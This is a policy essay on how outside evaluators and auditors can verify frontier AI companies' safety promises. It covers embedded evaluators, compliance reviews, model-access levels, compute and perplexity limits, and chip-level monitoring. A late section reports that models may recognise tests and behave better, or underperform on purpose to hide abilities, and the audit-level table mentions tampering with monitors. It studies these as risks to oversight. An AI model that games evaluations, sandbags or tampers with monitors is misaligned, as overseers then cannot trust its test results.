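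Apollo's narrow scope is an advantage because its four claims are specific enough that evidence could count against them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around such claims. An evaluator told to look at everything could spend months inside a company and produce only general impressions. The *Principles* also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The published terms give no evaluator at either company the power to delay a release.

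### Guests of the company

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would disqualify much of METR from auditing Anthropic.

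Some of this criticism applies less than it did in September. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports in October, and METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees, since it said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. All it accepted from Anthropic for the acceleration study was free use of the company's models. METR also disclosed that a member of the study's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed this person's work. The episode shows how few people are qualified to do these evaluations.

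Evaluators still depend on companies for access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future. An evaluator that loses its access can still publish its complaint, as the NRDC could have done if the Soviets had sent its seismologists home, but it then becomes a tracker, with only the information available to everyone else.

Money is a bigger problem for commercial evaluators. Anthropic says independent evaluators should not depend on the company financially, but it is paying Accenture directly. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better. No such fund exists yet. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors falsely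 passed many readings at plants that chose and paid them, which is a good reason not to let this interim arrangement become permanent.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites another concern, raised by Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face. She said that results are difficult to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that evaluators who test a model without the software around it may misjudge what the complete agent can do. A rival deciding whether to trust two companies needs comparable results from both.

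### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, five weeks before its embedded assessments began, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

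Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while trying to tell an evaluator something important, and outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what information was shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI signed up METR again in November, so it evidently doesn't object to all contact with the organisation.

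The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Anyone at OpenAI who wonders how frankly to answer an evaluator now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an evaluator. Speaking up was already risky, and the dismissals probably made it riskier. OpenAI could reduce that risk by putting in writing what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission. Its new protocols cover employee discussions, but the rule about formal confirmation protects the company more obviously than the employee.

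### An industry body instead of private contracts

An alternative would replace these separate contracts with an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities with the public to join FINRA. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules.

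An AI version could pay evaluators from fees collected from every frontier developer, so that no developer would pay its own evaluators. It could assign and rotate the evaluators, decide what they may see, and rule on disputed redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI currently settle all of these matters in their own contracts. A common standard would also address Solaiman's complaint that results can't be compared.

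People who otherwise disagree support parts of this design. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding, and aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help to fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. Sacks, who questioned METR's independence, wants auditors who are independent of every AI company. In the White House accord, six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of these positions includes support for a body with FINRA's power to punish.

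That power comes largely from the law. A broker can't resign from FINRA and keep trading with the public, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary body as soon as it received a bad report. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code shows how little an association may achieve when it never expels anyone. An AI body would also have only a handful of members, so each would supply a large share of its budget and could threaten to withdraw it. If competitors used the body to agree to hold back their products, that would revive Sacks's objection that they were forming a cartel, unless a government agency supervised the body as closely as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

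## What an outside party can measure about AI development

An evaluator with independent funding, a permanent desk and the right to publish still can't confirm every promise an AI company makes. Some promises produce public evidence on a known date, but others concern work that few outsiders see. The promise to slow down is of the second kind, even though it is the one rivals most need to check.

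### Six promises and the evidence for each

The easiest thing to check is whether a company published a document on time. Anyone can do this, and an archived copy settles later arguments about what the document contained. Only someone with inside information can tell whether employees follow the document.

A promise to test a model before release is harder to check. Outsiders can run the same test afterward, but the same result wouldn't prove that the company ran it before release. To confirm that, a reviewer needs to see dated logs and ask the people who approved the release what they had seen. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of review a confirmatory assessment. In what it calls a robustness assessment, outsiders test the model's safety with their own methods and may find that the company's test was too easy.

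Model weights can be stolen without anyone finding out, so the absence of known thefts doesn't show that a company has kept its promise to protect them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, mention at least two frontier developers that have had research secrets stolen, and think there have probably been many more cases. Records of who can access the weights and who has done so would be better evidence, as would tests in which hired attackers try to steal them, although a failed attempt shows only that a particular team failed on a particular date. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Like the chemical industry's certificates, it mainly concerns how a company manages the problem.

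If a company promises to hold back a dangerous model and then sells it, the public soon notices. The public is much less likely to hear about a model that only a few customers or employees can use. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model scored well above the best model Anthropic had released. A developer may also keep a model off the market for reasons other than safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discussed an unreleased model that Anthropic described in August and suggested that it might be too dangerous to release, or merely specialised for internal work. To learn why the model was withheld, an evaluator would have to read the record of the decision.

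Outsiders can barely tell whether a company follows its limits on internal use of a model. They would need logs of which employees and AI agents used the model, what permissions they had and who supervised them. Even then, an evaluator could learn only what the company had recorded. OpenAI's records would have been poor evidence in July, when the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

A promise to slow down AI development has no agreed unit of measurement. It could mean using less computing power, improving models more slowly, or having AI do less of the research, and a company could do one of these without the others.

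Nobody has measured how often each kind of check succeeds, so the ratings here are rough judgments.

| Promise | Public information | Use of the model | Internal documents and interviews | Full technical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | Near certainty | Adds nothing | Whether staff follow the document | Whether the company's systems match it |
| Test before release | The company's word | Whether the results hold up, but not when the company got them | Good evidence that the tests took place | Also whether the company released the version it tested |
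| Secure model weights | Weak: certificates and known thefts | Almost nothing | Fair: the rules, and who has access | Good on defences, weaker on past thefts |
| Hold back a dangerous model | Good on public releases, poor on private ones | Whether a released model is dangerous | Fair: release decisions and private customers | Good for every model the company declares |
| Limit internal use | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Fair: rules and staff accounts | Good if the logs are complete |
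| Slow development | Weak and late | Weak and late | Fair, with wide margins of error | Good on computing power, weaker on new ideas |

### Reviewing a company against its own rules

Checking most of the promises in a safety framework requires someone to compare the company's conduct with the framework's text. Homewood and colleagues call this a third-party compliance review. They leave the question of whether the framework is any good to a separate "adequacy" review.

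An outside party can sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and published policies, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports, shows how it turns those intentions into routines. Operational information, including staff interviews, shows whether people follow the routines. Technical information comes from the code, the monitoring systems and the models.

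The reviewer also needs a standard to compare the evidence with. She could interpret the framework as she goes, or first turn it into a list of controls. "We test for biological risks before release", for example, could become four questions about which tests were run, on which version, on what date, and who read the results. A list like this would have exposed the ambiguity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in time for the company to clarify the text before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

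A company can choose how demanding the review is. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads structural documents and the company announces only that a review took place, so a rival would learn almost nothing. In the comprehensive version, accountants and technical experts examine all four kinds of evidence every year and publish a summary. The company then delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. This delay is the feature most likely to change the company's behaviour, because a bad finding slows the company down as well as embarrassing it.

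Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to raise compliance, partly because researchers in other fields have found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. They also take companies' fear of leaks seriously, citing a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

### How closely a tester can examine a model

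Reviewing documents isn't enough when the promise depends on what a model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access for testers:

- AL1 is "black-box" access. Testers send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. They can also try versions without safety training or filters, and receive basic information about the training data and safeguards.
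- AL2 is "grey-box" access. Testers can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They learn more about how the company ran its own tests.
- AL3 is "white-box" access. Testers can see and change the model's internal activity, and they receive full internal test reports.

Giving testers more access to a model mainly reduces the chance that they miss a danger. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can read the model's probabilities may be able to calculate how likely that answer is. But the same probabilities can reveal the model's size and design, which the company may want to keep secret.

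What outsiders can measure also depends on how much time they have. Under the European Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include that minimum in AL1. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is long enough to run existing tests but seldom long enough to build new ones or investigate a strange result. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 clearly feasible for companies, but no outsider had yet tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

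### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who knew everything about one model would still lack information about the company's other models, its data centres and its decisions. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose rating whole audits, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Some of these researchers work for organisations that sell or perform evaluations, which gives them an interest in more auditing, but the group is frank about what each level would miss.

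| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What she could miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with use of one system and some documents | Standard tests found no sign of a particular danger | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Available | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with samples of logs, partial access to model internals and staff interviews | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
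| AAL-3 | Years, with all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, several audit teams and unannounced inspections | The company complied even if it was trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

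The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and said their cost estimates were very uncertain. Even so, several million dollars a year is very little for companies worth over a trillion dollars. Secrecy, staff shortages and unfinished technology are more likely obstacles than cost.

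AAL-2 might satisfy a customer who worries that a company is careless. It would be less reassuring to a rival that suspects cheating, because an auditor at that level assumes the company isn't actively deceiving her. Confirming a slowdown would require something like AAL-3, the lowest level at which an auditor could rule out a large secret training run. METR's ongoing work at Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3, since it has no fixed end date but doesn't cover the models' architecture.

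### Computing power as a measure of pace

For several years, the obvious way to measure pace was to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Larger runs generally produced more capable models, and the count is fairly easy to estimate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations.

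That number became a common boundary for the frontier, and California's SB 53 uses it to define the models it covers. But in December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each, often far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A company that had promised to stay below 10^26 could therefore have released most of that year's Claude models without breaking that promise.

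The measure has weakened because companies now get better results from each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined reduction is a factor of about 44. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so these figures may not carry over to frontier models. Even with frontier models, though, inspectors can't tell from counting chips whether a company has found better data.

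Some people think Anthropic's disclosure badly damages plans for international agreements that rely on counting computing power. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that unmonitored groups of chips might soon be large enough to be dangerous, if they weren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more computing power, and that the danger depends on how much the most harmful abilities require. Nesov is right that the disclosure doesn't settle this, but it does mean that any fixed limit would have to be lowered regularly to keep the same effect, and each reduction would cover more companies and smaller sites.

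Computing power still limits how many experiments a company can run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company's total computing use over a month may therefore be a better guide to its pace than the size of its largest training run.

### Measuring what the models have learned

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the result of training instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that developers should compare how well their models predict text they haven't seen. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the n tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its average loss is

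L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

Developers measure a model's loss, also called log-perplexity, after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Lower loss is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68. Crossing that interval would take OpenAI about seven weeks at the new rate, compared with eleven months at the old one.

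He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. An evaluator could check whether a company had kept to such a limit without learning how it trained its model, which would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The evaluator would need the model as it was after pretraining, a test text the company had never seen, and some assurance that the company had no better model elsewhere.

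Average loss per token isn't yet comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A company that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens would report an average of 0.69, while one that splits it into 1,800 would report 0.50 and appear to be far ahead. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, provided both companies used the same text. A company close to a limit would also have an incentive to score badly, and could leave text that resembles the test out of its training data to do so.

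A bigger problem is that pretraining is only part of the work. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. If OpenAI had promised in 2024 not to go below GPT-4o's loss, it could still have released o3. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining strength barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A rival tracking only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI had made almost no progress in that time.

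Anthropic raised a related objection. If developers limited pretraining, they might push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or use the time to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

The sudden acceleration in OpenAI's figures also has more than one possible explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI most likely struggled for two years to improve its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. A verifier might similarly mistake a temporary technical failure for compliance with a commitment.

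Outsiders can also track capabilities through public tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its combined index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete began rising 40% faster six months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. These tests reflect gains from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but they don't cover models that a company keeps internal.

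A promise about pace should probably use several measures at once, because each misses something different. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three others, which are how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outside evaluator would need to rate a random sample of the same work.

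### Following the chips inside a company

The most detailed plan for verifying a slowdown concerns the division of computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with its owner, the type of chip and the time used.
2. AI systems and employees classify each job by whether it helps to make models more capable.
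3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

In one example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its computing power on making models more capable, while one that is slowing down spends 20%. The second company could use the freed chips to serve customers instead of leaving them idle.

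Dean and Larsen say the basic version isn't robust enough, because a company could use chips outside the system or misclassify its research. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, the auditor could easily tell 66% from 20%, but she couldn't rule out a secret training run. In a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks at the speed assumed earlier.

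Percentages can also mislead if the company is growing. A company that cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its computing power but acquires 3.3 times as many chips does as much of that research as before. The promise should therefore limit the total as well as the share. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of its computing power, so there is no public test of how well an outsider could verify such figures.

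### Checking from the hardware up

If a country admits no evaluators, outside parties must check its developers in a different way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides this checking into three parts: tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres, and finding hidden ones.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered site.

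Known sites are harder, since inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. Researchers have proposed several methods:

- *Replaying part of the training.* The developer regularly saves copies of the model and a record of the data used. An inspector repeats randomly chosen stretches and checks that the results agree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this method, known as proof-of-learning.
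- *Recording network traffic.* *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but the record is only raw evidence, and someone still has to show that the work complied.
- *Adding a guard to the chip.* A second processor in a tamper-proof case would keep records and erase its secrets if anyone broke in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a description of enforcement through chips as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

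None of these appears ready for a frontier data centre. In one early trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested a system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions, but only on small models outside normal operation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any chip whose activity inspectors can't verify. Inspectors would find it much easier to confirm that a chip is off, but its owner would lose all the legitimate work the chip could do.

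Outside measurement is weakest for hidden data centres. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months, or 3 × 10^25 in about three. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it wasn't looking for small sites. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, which leaves hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, without a known owner.

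A company that was cheating would still be tempted to use monitored data centres, because they have most of the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could look there for undeclared training methods. They might then discover a method that a company had invented in secret when the company tried to use it on a large scale. They wouldn't catch a project that did everything in secret.

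### Staged behaviour, hidden projects and short visits

Tests of almost every promise can mislead an evaluator, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might have been partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as their loss falls, so a method that works this year may fail on the next model.

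Testers can respond by using versions without safety training, training the model to do its best, or examining its internal activity for signs that it is holding back. This last method has worked on some open models. Brundage and colleagues also want tests run where the developer can't watch, so that the developer can't train future models to pass them. None of these methods can prove that a model will behave the same way once it is in use, which is a good reason to monitor real use as well.

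A short visit can also miss rare breaches, because the auditor has time to check only some decisions. Suppose a company makes 200 safety decisions a year and breaks its rules in 10 of them. An auditor who checks 20 decisions at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one breach. If there was only one breach, the chance falls to 10%, well below the 30% that deterred cheating in the one-developer example. The most serious breaches may well be rare, such as a single release that skipped a safeguard. So auditors should check every release and every similarly serious decision, and sample only the routine ones.

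An auditor's conclusions also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend inspecting slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing large training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring deployed systems automatically. An audit should state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change.

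Sampling cannot detect a project the company hasn't recorded. Auditors can compare the chips a company owns with the work it has logged, but as the 6% example shows, even a small gap could be enough for a large training run. They can also arrive unannounced, compare public documents with private ones, and assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to employees who report stolen models or unlogged computing power. A bounty would give employees a reason to report, as damages did for cheated merchants, but it would have to be large enough to compensate for a lost career.
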